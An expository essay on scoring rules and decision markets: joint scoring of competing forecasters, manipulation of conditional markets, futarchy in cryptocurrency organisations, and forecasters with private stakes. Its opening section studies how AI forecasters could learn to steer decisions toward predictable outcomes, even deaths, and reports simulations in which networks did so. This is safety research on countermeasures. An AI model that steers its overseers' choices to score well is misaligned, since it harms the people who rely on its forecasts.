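### Forecasting by AI systems

Hudson developed the rule with AI forecasters in mind. One proposal for using very capable AI safely, known as *Oracle AI*, is to have it only answer questions and make predictions. But a system that pursues accuracy might steer people towards predictable outcomes, and in the extreme case towards their deaths, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

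A system could learn to steer outcomes with its forecasts even if nobody deliberately trained it to. It might learn to search for whichever forecast has the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep the systems that score well, including those that do so by steering. A system trained only on historical data might keep pursuing accuracy when its forecasts influence the outcome. Current training methods adjust a system in small steps, but future methods might work differently.

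Hudson also considers AI systems that learn by proposing actions and receiving feedback. In the real world, only one proposal can be carried out, so developers might judge the others by their forecast results. A forecaster that favoured predictable actions would then teach the system proposing actions to choose ones that are easy to predict, even if nobody wants them.

To test the joint scoring rule, Hudson ran a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings supplied the true probabilities. The simulated decision maker had randomly generated preferences and usually chose the actions with the best forecasts. Other neural networks learned to forecast the outcomes under the logarithmic rule. Hudson let their training take account of how each forecast would affect the decision, so that they could learn to steer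 it.

Networks trained on their own scores became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they influenced the choice. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at about that point the decision maker's utility stopped rising. The problem reinforced itself, because the less accurate the forecast for an action became, the more a network gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

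Hudson compared these networks with two competitive versions. In one, a network competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson switched off random parts of a network so that it produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other. In both versions, accuracy improved for the chosen actions and for all actions together, and the decision maker's utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

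In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision, and compared competition with training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the decision. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as ignoring the effect. The theory predicts this, because identical forecasts receive identical scores, so a network gains nothing by changing which action the decision maker takes. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than ignoring the effect did, and left the decision maker better off. Its advantage over competition between identical copies was not statistically significant.

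Hudson's results changed little when he averaged the reports, used the quadratic rule, added more forecasters, or limited the random choice to actions with above-median expected utility. The results are encouraging but don't test the hardest parts of the theory. The decision maker always chose partly at random, whereas the main theorem is about a choice made without randomness. The competing forecasts also came from the same network, so they differed only slightly.

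### Forecasters who believe different things

The most doubtful assumption is that all the forecasters share the same beliefs. Without it, the incentive to steer can return.

In the solar and wind example, Anna could profit from Ben's false report of 1/10 for wind by getting the company to build wind. That threat is useful if Ben is lying. But if he is honestly mistaken and Anna knows it, she still gains by reporting just over 2/3 for wind, and the company makes an investment with a 40% chance of a profit instead of one with a 67% chance.

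Steering can also return in its original form. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 10% to 80%. Anna knows this, while Ben knows nothing and reports 50% for everything. The hospital averages the two reports. If Anna is honest, the averages are 65% with the treatment and 30% without it, so the hospital treats the patient and Anna expects to beat Ben by 0.3² = 0.09. If she reports 9% with the treatment and 10% without it, the averages are 29.5% and 30%, so the hospital withholds the treatment and she expects to beat Ben by 0.4² = 0.16. She gains 0.07 by lying, the same amount a single forecaster would gain under the ordinary quadratic rule.

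When Hudson and Johannes Treutlein first proposed the rule in 2023, Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that a subsidy has a similar effect. Suppose the hospital starts with its own forecast of 50% for each option and pays both forecasters for improving on it. The starting forecast then takes the place of the ignorant Ben. Even if Anna and Ben both know the truth, each expects to earn 0.16 if the hospital withholds the treatment and 0.09 if it provides it. If both report 9% for the treatment, neither wants to correct the other, because an honest report would lead the hospital to provide the treatment, which would reduce their pay. The decision maker can safely pay a fixed fee, but not a reward that depends on how much the forecasters improve its information about the action taken.

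Another difficulty arises when Anna and Ben have different private information. The decision maker's choice of action is then evidence about Ben's report, and so about his information. Anna therefore does best to forecast the action's success given that the decision maker takes it. As in the product launch example, this forecast can differ from the one she would make on her own evidence.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would make forecasters with private information honest, and came to doubt that one exists. Repeated public forecasts might still converge on the forecasters' combined knowledge, which Hudson has conjectured but not proved. The obvious danger is that forecasters would lie in early rounds to mislead their rivals.

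A more practical answer is to use two copies of the same AI model. This gives them the same information, but whether they have a reason to be accurate then depends on their decision theory. A copy has a reason to be accurate if it treats its rival's report as fixed, but not if it expects its rival to match whatever it reports, because it would then expect every report to score zero. Another option is to use different models of similar ability and hope that neither can tell where the other will be wrong.

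The follow-up paper by Hudson and colleagues has the forecasters report in turn, but its theorems still assume shared beliefs. Its experiments use one model for all the forecasters, so the forecasters again have the same information.

### Forecasters who cooperate

With exactly two forecasters, the payments give them no reason to collude, because their combined pay is zero whatever they report. They could still cooperate for some reason outside the contest, such as a bribe or a shared interest in the decision.

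Larger groups are more vulnerable. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, study ordinary forecasts, where no decision is at stake. They show that under the common scoring rules, any coalition of two or more forecasters that leaves someone out can profit whenever its members disagree. Suppose Anna thinks an event has a 20% chance, Ben thinks 80%, and a third forecaster competes with them. If Anna and Ben both report 50%, their quadratic scores add up to 1.5 whether or not the event happens, compared with 1.32 if they report honestly. After subtracting the rivals' scores, the pair is certain to gain 0.09 at the third forecaster's expense. An intermediary such as a website could arrange this without the forecasters knowing and keep the profit.

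Later work removes this weakness for ordinary forecasts. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden found payments that reward honesty and never let a group guarantee itself a larger total. Members could still gain on average, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) offers two payments that prevent this as well. But the uniqueness theorem rules out symmetric payments of any form other than Hudson's, so a decision maker can't substitute these, and it is easier to use only two forecasters.

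### Dividing the work between two forecasters

Oesterheld also asked whether a decision maker with two forecasters needs the contest. As in his example with Conitzer, one forecaster could recommend an action in return for a share of the result, and the other could forecast that action's outcome in return for an ordinary proper score. The decision maker would get as much as under Hudson's rule. Splitting the roles has the advantage that both forecasters stay honest even if they know different things, though it doesn't by itself combine what they know.

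Hudson replied that under this scheme the decision maker must specify its utility to pay the first forecaster. If people could do that properly, they could train an AI system to maximise that utility and would need forecasts less. Oesterheld answered that paying a share requires judging only the outcome that happens, which may be much easier than comparing whole probability distributions, as Hudson's rule requires.

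Hudson considers it safer for a person to see the possible consequences before choosing than to reward a system afterwards for a high rating. The published paper adds that an outcome might change the decision maker's values or its ability to report them honestly. A forecaster paid according to the final rating would have an incentive to bring about such an outcome.

Oesterheld agreed that the person should perhaps choose, but noted that this doesn't favour either method. A decision maker can ask for forecasts of every action, choose an action personally, and still pay the forecaster according to how it turns out. He also worried that people may be easier to mislead about large distributions than about a single result. Forecasters would then have an incentive to find actions whose forecasts look good to a person, whether or not the actions are good. The joint scoring rule ensures that the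 probabilities for the action taken are accurate, but not that the decision maker understands them.

They did agree that Hudson's rule serves a wider range of preferences, including those that don't follow expected utility. Oesterheld thought this mattered little, because he considers expected utility by far the most plausible standard. For a company that wants the highest average profit and can measure it, his scheme requires less, since the two forecasters don't have to share any beliefs. A hospital or government that can compare forecasts but can't agree on how to put a number on the result has more reason to use Hudson's rule.

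## Markets whose prices choose the action

Under Hudson's rule, the energy company would ask a fixed group of forecasters for reports and pay each for beating the others. It could instead let anyone trade and pay each trader for improving on the previous trader's price. Hanson's conditional markets become a *decision market* when the decision maker uses their prices to choose an action. The company would run one market for solar and one for wind, build the technology with the higher closing price, and refund trades in the other market.

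### Paying for improvements to the price

Only a few people may know anything about a company's investments, and they may never find anyone to trade with. Hanson later solved this problem with an automated *market maker*, a program that always offers to trade and whose losses the company covers. His *market scoring rule* starts with a forecast that any trader may replace. The trader receives the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced.

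Traders can do this by buying and selling shares. Suppose each share pays $1 after a success, and the price in dollars always equals the number of shares sold so far. A trader who raises the price from r₀ to r buys r − r₀ shares and pays, on average, the price halfway between the two. If the trader believes the chance of success is p, the expected gain is

½[(r₀ − p)² − (r − p)²].

The first square measures how wrong the old price was, and the second measures how wrong the new one is. If no decision depends on the price, the trader does best by moving it to p. Each trader's starting score is the previous trader's final score, so the company pays only for the difference in score between the first and last forecasts, however many people trade. In this small market, with an opening price of 50 cents, the company can lose at most 12.5 cents.

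### Overstating the worse action

Suppose one action has an 80% chance of success and a price of 80 cents, while a second has a 75% chance and a price of 20 cents. The last trader knows both chances but would earn nothing by correcting the second price to 75 cents, because the decision maker would still take the first action and cancel the trade.

The trader can instead push the second price just above 80 cents. The decision maker then takes the worse action, and the trader expects to gain

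½[(0.20 − 0.75)² − (0.80 − 0.75)²] = 0.15.

The trader has bought 0.6 shares at an average price of 50 cents, and each share is worth 75 cents. The trader overpays slightly for the last part of the purchase, but that loss is small compared with the gain from making the whole purchase count.

A later trader would not profit from correcting the choice. Selling the second action back down to 75 cents earns nothing, because the decision maker would then take the first action and cancel the sale. Buying the first action above 80 cents would also correct the choice, but at a small expected loss.

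### Running down the better action

Chen and colleagues describe the opposite trick, in which a trader makes the better of two job candidates look incompetent. The trick also works in the energy market. Suppose new turbines have raised wind's chance of a profit to 3/4, and the market prices wind correctly at 75 cents. Solar's chance is still 2/3, but its price is only 33 cents. The company has set up a larger market, where the market maker sells four shares instead of one as the price rises from zero to $1.

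A trader who only corrects solar's price earns nothing, because the company builds wind. If the trader also sells wind down to just below 67 cents, the company builds solar. The trader has then bought 4/3 solar shares at an average price of 50 cents each, and each share is worth 67 cents. The expected gain is 4/3 × 1/6 = 2/9, or about 22 cents.

In this case, a later trader can reverse the manipulation. Buying wind back up to 75 cents makes the company build wind, and the buyer expects to gain about 1.4 cents. This cancels the manipulator's solar purchase and makes the sale of wind count, at an expected loss of 1.4 cents. A manipulator worried about such a correction could instead overstate solar by pushing its price just above 75 cents. This would earn about 21 cents, and nobody would profit from restoring the right choice.

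### Why every pricing rule has this weakness

Othman and Sandholm proved that no market scoring rule prevents these manipulations when the decision maker follows the max rule. Their own payment rule makes a single forecaster want the best action taken, because that forecaster expects to earn p² − (r − p)². But a trader in a market expects to earn this amount minus the previous forecast's expected score, p² − (r₀ − p)². The p² terms cancel, which removes the trader's interest in success.

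The same reasoning applies to every other strictly proper scoring rule. A trader can earn money if the chosen action's price was badly wrong, but not if it was already right, and so has a reason to get the mispriced action chosen. If the two actions are almost equally good, the trader can do this with a tiny overstatement that costs almost nothing. Oesterheld's warning about Hudson's rule, that paying forecasters for improving on an initial forecast brings back the incentive to steer the decision, therefore applies to these markets too.

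The harm can be much larger than the five percentage points lost in the first example. In that market, a trader who finds an action priced at 20 cents but worth 75 cents could push its price to $1 and still expect to gain 12 cents. The decision maker might then choose that action over one that was almost certain to succeed.

Othman and Sandholm therefore designed pricing rules that limit the damage. One way to do this is an exponential rule, in which the number of shares sold for each cent the price rises is proportional to e^(Kr), where r is the current price. The market maker then sells many more shares at high prices than at low ones, so a trader who overstates an action's chance must buy many overpriced shares. A short calculation shows that no trader can profit from a single purchase that pushes the price more than 1/K above the action's true chance.

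With K = 10, the limit is ten percentage points. But a given error costs a trader about 22,000 times as much near a price of $1 as near zero, so traders would have little reason to correct the prices of unpromising actions, even though one of these might be the best.

### Contracts on the decision, and a price that guides effort

Othman and Sandholm also considered *joint contracts*, which cover the action and the outcome together and are never cancelled. The energy company would offer four of them, such as "the company builds wind and makes a profit", and exactly one would pay $1. The company would forecast its chance of profit if it builds wind by dividing the price of "wind and profit" by the combined price of the two wind contracts.

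This gives traders a new reason to influence the decision. All else being equal, they profit most by bringing about the decision that people least expect. Suppose everyone expects the company to build solar, so "wind and profit" costs 2 cents and "wind and loss" costs 3 cents. The forecast for wind is then 40%. The last trader can buy both contracts cheaply, with enough extra of the first to raise the forecast for wind above the one for solar. The company then builds wind, and one of the two contracts pays $1 whether the company makes a profit or a loss.

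Their other design has a single market, and the decision maker uses its price to decide how much effort to make. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of finishing on time, or 90% with extra staff. The manager adds staff if the price falls below 50 cents, and it is now exactly 50. Anna knows the project is in trouble. If she sells the price down to 30 cents, the manager adds staff, the chance rises to 90% and she expects to lose 10 cents. If she buys, the manager doesn't add staff, so the chance stays at 30% and she overpays.

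A rational trader in Anna's position does not trade, because the market cannot pay her for a warning that the manager will act on. The project goes ahead without the extra staff, even though she had the information that would have saved it.

### The repaired market

Chen and colleagues fix the decision market by choosing the action with a lottery over all the actions and dividing each trader's score by the chance the lottery gave the chosen action, which is called inverse-probability scoring. In the example with true chances of 80% and 75%, a trader who honestly corrects the second price from 20 to 75 cents now expects to gain 15.1 cents, compared with 15.0 cents for pushing it above 80 cents.

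The manipulation was profitable before because traders earned nothing for an honest correction. They now earn the correction's full value, whichever action the decision maker is likely to take. Chen and colleagues show that the market gives risk-neutral traders the same incentives as a set of separate prediction markets in which every action was certain to be taken.

The small chances that can make the company owe enormous payments also put traders at risk of large losses, because they may have to pay the company if they make a forecast worse.

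*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market with ordinary buying and selling. Each security is tied to one action and one outcome. If both occur, it pays $1 divided by the probability of choosing that action; otherwise it pays nothing. If the company will choose wind 5% of the time, a "wind and profit" security pays $20. If wind has a 40% chance of making a profit, the security is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $20 = 40 cents, which matches the 40% forecast. Unlike in Hanson's market, a buyer gets no refund if the company builds solar.

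Traders pay for their securities in advance, so they can't lose more than they paid, but the company takes on more risk. In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, the market maker uses the logarithmic rule for two actions whose forecasts start at 50%. One trader raises the first forecast to 88% and lowers the second to 27%. The table shows the largest possible losses for two probabilities of choosing the first action.

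| Type of market | Chance of the first action | Trader's largest loss | Company's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Scores | 5% | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Securities | 50% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Securities | 5% | 2.1 | 37.9 |

If the company sells securities, it can't calculate a limit on its loss in advance. Someone could spend $100 on 100 pairs of wind securities, each pair covering both a profit and a loss. The buyer would make no money on average and the forecast wouldn't change, but the company would owe $2,000 if it built wind. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest letting outside insurers take on this risk by selling such pairs. The company can instead buy securities from traders, which fixes its largest loss in advance but leaves the traders with debts they may not be able to pay.

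### Whether the price combines what traders know

These honesty results all concern a trader who trades only once or trades last. A trader who expects to trade again may do better by misleading the others first and profiting from their mistakes later. A decision maker mainly needs to know whether the final price reflects the traders' combined knowledge.

For ordinary prediction markets, the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that in equilibrium the price comes to reflect the traders' combined information if the contracts are *separable*. This condition rules out cases where the traders all agree on a price that their combined information would change. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two coins match, and Anna has seen one coin and Ben the other. Together they know the answer, but each of them thinks the chance is 50%, so neither moves the price from 50 cents. A separate contract on each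 coin would solve the problem. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) concludes that strategic trading is not what makes pooling fail.

Traders may still delay trading. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes earlier work in which they all rush to trade when their evidence is independent signs of the same fact, because latecomers have less to add. When their pieces of evidence are worth more together, each trader may prefer to wait until the others have revealed theirs. A company that must decide by Friday might then see very little useful trading before Friday afternoon.

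Wang and Pfeiffer argue that these findings carry over to the repaired decision market because it gives the same incentives as separate prediction markets. There is no comparable guarantee for Hanson's original design, which always chooses the action with the best price. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, which uses a decision market as one step in a method for choosing public projects, assumes that the last participant knows everything the traders collectively know. This is a strong assumption, since the paper also acknowledges that traders may misreport to change the decision.

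### Manipulation in the laboratory

Two experiments tested whether people manipulate conditional markets at all. One was the experiment by Teschner and colleagues described earlier, in which randomising the choice of urn brought little benefit. The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls. The experimenters displayed the expected payout in each market and excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules. In the rounds designed to tempt participants to manipulate the markets, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

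In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone for eight rounds. Some were in control groups, where prices could not influence the choice because the experimenters either drew from both urns or tossed a coin. The worse urn still had the higher price 17% to 19% of the time in these groups, compared with about 22% when prices did influence the choice. Manipulation therefore occurred, but it added only a few percentage points to a large amount of ordinary error. In the tempting rounds, the two prices together were about 33 percentage points from the truth in the control group with draws from both urns, and the incentive to manipulate added nearly six.

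In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs and had a clock, so each could try to trade last. The errors were no larger when the prices determined the choice than when a coin flip did. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation and that the problem is not substantial in practice.

Their data don't support a claim this strong. The estimated effect was a decrease of 0.6 points in the combined error, with a standard error of 5. The result is therefore compatible with an increase of nearly six points, as in the first experiment, and with no effect. We also can't infer much about professional traders with large sums at stake from eight rounds played for a couple of dollars. Teschner and colleagues themselves mention the American Civics Exchange, a political prediction market that awarded monthly prizes based on current prices. Within a month, traders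 were pushing prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to a random closing time.

Closing a market at a random time makes it harder to push the price at the last minute, but in a decision market it can also leave the price biased. In Dynomight's example with the rigged coin, traders who didn't know when the market would close kept the price biased until the end.

### Governing organisations by market

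Governments have been reluctant to try decision markets. *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* discusses the best-known attempt, the Policy Analysis Market, which was meant to forecast the consequences of American policy choices in the Middle East. In 2003, senators objected to what they saw as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled the market before it opened.

Most real uses since then have been in cryptocurrency. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a group that manages shared money through software, usually by a vote of its token holders. Some DAOs have replaced these votes with markets. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* put the money governed by such markets at $50.5 million across 22 organisations, an average of about $2.3 million each.

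The main platform is MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains it with an imaginary organisation that spends too much on rewards for its users. Someone proposes to cut the rewards by 70%, and two markets open for trading the organisation's token. Trades in one count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other only if it fails. If the average price over the trading period is at least 3% higher in the "pass" market, the proposal takes effect.

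Averaging over the whole period stops a manipulator from succeeding with a single trade at the last moment. The 3% threshold guards against relying on a small price gap. *Predicting Decisions and Their Effects*, a post on the *Volokh Conspiracy*, warns that a gap between $30.00 and $30.01 may be noise. It adds that when a decision barely affects the price, traders have little reason to study the decision and will study everything else that moves the price.

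A determined proposer can still hold the price up for the whole period. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers a proposer who offers to do work for the organisation and then buys in the "pass" market. If few people trade against the proposal, the proposer gets paid and never does the work. If many do, the proposer either spends more to prop up the price or does the work, whichever is cheaper. The organisation approves the proposal as though the work were certain to be done.

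### What the cryptocurrency decisions show

MetaDAO has used markets to make consequential decisions, sometimes against the wishes of the people in charge. Christopher's *The Beauty of Futarchy* describes a proposal to destroy some of MetaDAO's own tokens that passed in the market although the team opposed it. In 2025, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, market prices led MetaDAO to reject the sale of $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at 30% to 40% below the market price.

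The rejection was probably in the interest of existing owners, but this was a fairly easy case. At the market price, those tokens were worth between $8.6 million and $10 million, so the sale would have given the firms a discount of at least $2.6 million. Traders did not need to pool much scattered knowledge to recognize a cost of that size. Nobody can observe whether the firms' money and connections would have made up for it.

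The most disputed decision concerned Ranger Finance, a trading company on Solana. In March 2026, a proposal by owners of its token to liquidate its treasury passed after three days of trading on MetaDAO's markets (SolanaFloor, 2026). The owners accused the company of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors. SolanaFloor reported that about $5 million was withdrawn for redistribution. Supporters said the market had protected investors from a failing team, while critics said uninformed traders had forced a bad decision.

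Ranger later closed, and blamed this partly on the liquidation, which it said had upset its plans for staff, suppliers and growth, and partly on the hacking of Drift, another Solana platform. The closure can't settle the argument, because taking away a company's money makes it more likely to close, whether or not it would have succeeded otherwise. A market that compares token prices can also favour liquidation simply because the cash in the treasury is worth more than the tokens trade for.

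An approved proposal might never be carried out. Solana Compass reports that in 2026 the owners of a token called ZKFG approved a buyout through MetaDAO's markets on the third attempt. An earlier proposal had also passed, but nobody executed it. In such a case, the "pass" price forecasts what happens after approval rather than what the proposed action would do.

Weidener and Shilina studied 13 DAOs that fund science and simulated how markets might have judged proposals that one of them, VitaDAO, had already voted on. Such a simulation can show how often markets and votes might disagree, but not how well real traders would have decided, since nobody had money at stake.

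### A comparison with a committee

The most informative record comes from Optimism, an organisation that supports a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain. In 2025 it let a market and its usual committee, the Grants Council, each pick five projects from the same list of 22 to see which would choose projects that attracted more deposits. Each project picked by either was to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens.

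The traders used play money. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the Council agreed on two projects. Over 84 days, deposits in the market's five picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the Council's top five.

That gap depended mainly on one project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point below the cut-off. The market's picks included the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst. The market and the Council each chose only three projects that the other did not, so Optimism cautioned against reading much into the comparison.

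The forecasts were poor. The market predicted total growth of about $239 million for its five picks, but one reader of the findings calculated that the actual figure was about $31 million. Its top pick, Rocket Pool, was forecast to gain $59 million but stayed at zero. Optimism suspects that play money let traders exaggerate without losing real money, and that traders inflated some forecasts to win grants for particular projects. A decision market can still rank options usefully when all its prices are too high, because only their order determines the choice.

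Council members disputed the comparison. One complained that they had received little more than a list of names, without the plans they normally evaluate, and suggested that a random selection would have been a better benchmark. *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* contains a similar complaint that the experiment turned the Council into a forecaster and gave it no information about how projects would use the money. Optimism answered that the Council had been free to run its usual application process.

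A separate analysis, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, examined whether the grants caused the growth. The projects ranked fifth and sixth by the market had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant, so projects just above and below the cutoff can serve as a rough natural experiment. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's growth before the grants. With five funded projects and 17 others, the analysis could not rule out a real benefit.

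The way Optimism framed the question made this result more likely. Traders forecast how much each project would grow if it received a grant, and the grants went to the projects with the highest forecasts. A project that would have grown just as fast without a grant could therefore win one. Zezulka and Genin's example has the same problem, because the jobseekers' risk of unemployment did not show how much training would help them. To direct grants to where they made the most difference, the market would also have needed a price for each project's growth without a grant.

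## When the forecaster cares which action is taken

Optimism suspected that some traders inflated forecasts to win grants for projects they favoured. The theory so far has assumed that forecasters care only about pay, but such traders, like many advisers, also care about the decision itself. For example, a division head may overstate the demand for a product so that the company develops it in her division. Decision makers can't just ignore such people, because those who know most about a choice often have a stake in it.

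Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, works out how to pay forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In his model, the forecaster's total return is its pay plus its private benefit from the decision its report leads to. The action doesn't affect the event being forecast, so the decision maker can check the forecast against the outcome whichever action is taken, and the only remaining difficulty is the conflict of interest. One of his examples is a mayor who asks for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, a choice that doesn't change the weather.

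### A private benefit of 0.1

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 50%, and pays the forecaster by the quadratic rule. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a private benefit worth 0.1 if the mayor rents the hall.

If he believes the chance of rain is 20%, his expected score is 0.84 if he reports honestly and 0.75 if he reports 50%. But reporting 50% also brings the benefit of 0.1, for a total of 0.85. In general, reporting 50% when he believes the chance is p lowers his expected score by (0.5 − p)². Lying is better for him whenever this is less than 0.1, which is true of every belief between about 18% and 50%.

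The mayor can lose far more than the forecaster gains. Suppose the ceremony is worth 1 to her if the venue suits the weather (the park if it is dry, the hall if it rains) and 0 otherwise. If the chance of rain, p, is below 50%, renting the hall lowers her expected payoff by 1 − 2p. When p is just above 18%, she loses 0.63, more than six times the private benefit that caused the loss.

### Deducting the benefit

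If the mayor knows about the benefit, she can deduct 0.1 from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall. His total return is then just his quadratic score, so honesty is strictly optimal again. Boutilier calls such a payment a *compensation rule*. Its general form is

s(r, o) − b(a, o),

where s is an ordinary proper score and b(a, o) is the forecaster's private benefit when the decision maker takes action a and outcome o occurs. The deduction can depend on the outcome. The division head, for instance, may gain influence if the company develops the product but lose it if the product then fails.

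Boutilier proves that a payment is strictly proper for such a forecaster if and only if it has this form and s is strictly proper. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, because she deducts only the benefit of the action she takes. The same deduction works with the payments for conditional forecasts described earlier, since the forecaster's total return then equals what the original payment would have given someone with no stake.

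The deduction lowers the mayor's bill, but it may make the forecaster unwilling to take part. If he thinks she will rent the hall without a forecast, he can get his 0.1 by staying silent. He is certain to take part only if honest reporting always brings him at least as much in total as his favourite decision would. The cheapest proper payment that guarantees this is 0.1 when the mayor uses the park and nothing when she rents the hall. This payment makes him indifferent between all reports, so she has to add a small ordinary score to make honesty strictly best.

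In general, the compensation may have to be as large as the biggest difference between the forecaster's benefits from any two actions. An adviser who stands to make $1 million from a project may need to be paid $1 million to advise against it. Boutilier therefore recommends using forecasters whose interests match the decision maker's or whose stakes are comparatively small. A manager can also require employees to give forecasts, even if doing so leaves the employees worse off.

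### When the benefit is only partly known

Suppose the mayor knows only that the benefit is between 0.08 and 0.12, and deducts 0.10. If the benefit is 0.12, the forecaster still gains 0.02 when she rents the hall, so he reports 50% for any belief between about 36% and 50%. If the benefit is 0.08, she has deducted too much, so he prefers the park and reports just under 50% for any belief between 50% and about 64%. In either case, she loses at most 0.28.

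Boutilier derives general limits of this kind. Let e be the most that the forecaster can still gain by changing the decision, and let m be the smallest curvature of the truthful expected score G. With two outcomes, the report is wrong by at most

√(2e/m).

For the quadratic rule, m is 2, which gives the 14 percentage points found above. If the decision maker knows each private benefit to within an interval of width δ and deducts the midpoint, then e is at most δ. The decision maker's loss is at most the size of the misreport times the rate at which the gap in expected utility between the two actions changes with the forecast. In the mayor's case, this rate is 2. The loss is limited because a false report matters only if it changes the decision, and near the threshold the mayor is almost indifferent between the venues.

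Because of the square root, better information reduces the mayor's largest loss less than proportionally. Reducing e from 0.1 to 0.02 cuts the loss only from 0.63 to 0.28. Multiplying the score by five has the same effect.

It is more efficient to curve G sharply only near the threshold, as Boutilier suggests. The extreme case is a curve with a corner there, as in the zero-one rule, which pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs.

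| Payment | Mayor's largest loss if e = 0.1 | Mayor's largest loss if e = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Five times the quadratic rule | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Zero-one rule | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The zero-one rule does well because it pays the forecaster exactly what the ceremony is worth to the mayor, which amounts to a share. On its own, it reveals only whether the chance of rain is above or below 50%, but the mayor can add a small quadratic score to learn the exact chance. With more than two actions, Boutilier would put the most curvature at the thresholds where a wrong choice does the most harm. Extra curvature generally raises the expected payment, and he leaves open how to compute the best compromise.

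The mayor could also ask the forecaster how much he stands to gain. Boutilier reports preliminary results with Sandholm suggesting that no payment can generally make a forecaster honest about both the event and its own interests if the decision maker always takes the best action. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes an auction designed to elicit both.

### Panels of experts with competing interests

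In a market, if a biased trader distorts the price, other traders can profit by correcting it. Boutilier describes a model by Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea in which attempts to manipulate prices can even make them more accurate, because the attempts encourage others to trade. A decision maker who consults a fixed panel of experts doesn't have this protection.

Responding to forecasts gradually doesn't solve the problem either. Boutilier suggests that if the decision maker randomises, with probabilities that change smoothly with the forecast, a sufficiently curved scoring rule can make honesty optimal. This seems too hopeful when the private benefit is unknown. Suppose the mayor rents the hall with a probability equal to the reported chance of rain, r, and deducts nothing. The forecaster's average benefit is then 0.1r, and his best report is five percentage points above his belief. As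 with performative forecasts, a small enough exaggeration always raises his benefit by more than it lowers his expected score.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that this is unavoidable when the decision maker doesn't know the experts' interests. In their example, a city asks experts for the chance of an extreme weather event within five years. It plans to spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $100 million times the average forecast. Some experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that the barriers would devalue. Unless the city ignores the forecasts, no way of paying the experts from a finite budget can guarantee that the city spends what their true beliefs call for, however small their private interests are.

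Wüthrich and colleagues show how to limit the damage. Under their *adaptive-payment mechanism*, the decision maker follows the reports as planned and concentrates the rewards for accuracy where the decision responds most strongly to the reports, much as Boutilier does near a threshold. In the flood example, spending rises in a straight line, so the payment is a form of the quadratic rule. With 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, an expert who reports 90% receives about $125,000 if the event happens and $50,000 if it doesn't.

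Suppose one of these experts would privately receive 0.1% of whatever the city spends. That expert does best to exaggerate by six percentage points, which adds $300,000 to the spending. The mechanism guarantees that the error is at most

6 × (γ/β) × ℓ²/n,

where γ is the experts' total private interest per dollar spent, β is the budget, ℓ is the slope of the spending rule (here $100 million) and n is the number of experts. In this case the limit is $600,000. For spending rules of this type, no other mechanism can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant and a factor that grows slowly with n.

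Under the formula, consulting more experts on the same budget, as Wüthrich and colleagues recommend, reduces manipulation only if the additional experts have little at stake. If every expert received 0.1% of the spending, they would all exaggerate by six points and the city would overspend by $6 million, whether it asked 20 experts or 200. With more experts, each would also be paid less and have less reason to study the question.

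If the decision jumps at a threshold, no budget can guarantee an error smaller than a sixteenth of the jump. This is compatible with Boutilier's more reassuring limits because he measures the loss in utility. A mayor who moves the ceremony indoors when the chance of rain is 49% changes her plan completely but loses almost no utility.

### Making bribes unprofitable

The city can do better if the experts' private interests come from bribes, because the briber has to pay for them. Suppose a construction company earns 5% of the spending as profit and can offer experts a percentage of the spending. Under the $5 million budget, promising 0.1% to one expert adds $300,000 to the spending and $15,000 to the company's profit. But the city spends at least $30 million whatever the forecasts are, so the bribe costs at least $30,000. The company is better off offering nothing, and the experts report honestly.

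Wüthrich and colleagues prove that in this example a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough to deter all such bribes. That is $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100. Using data from Uganda, they also simulated a lender who relies on recommendations about borrowers, and found that the mechanism can raise the lender's profit.

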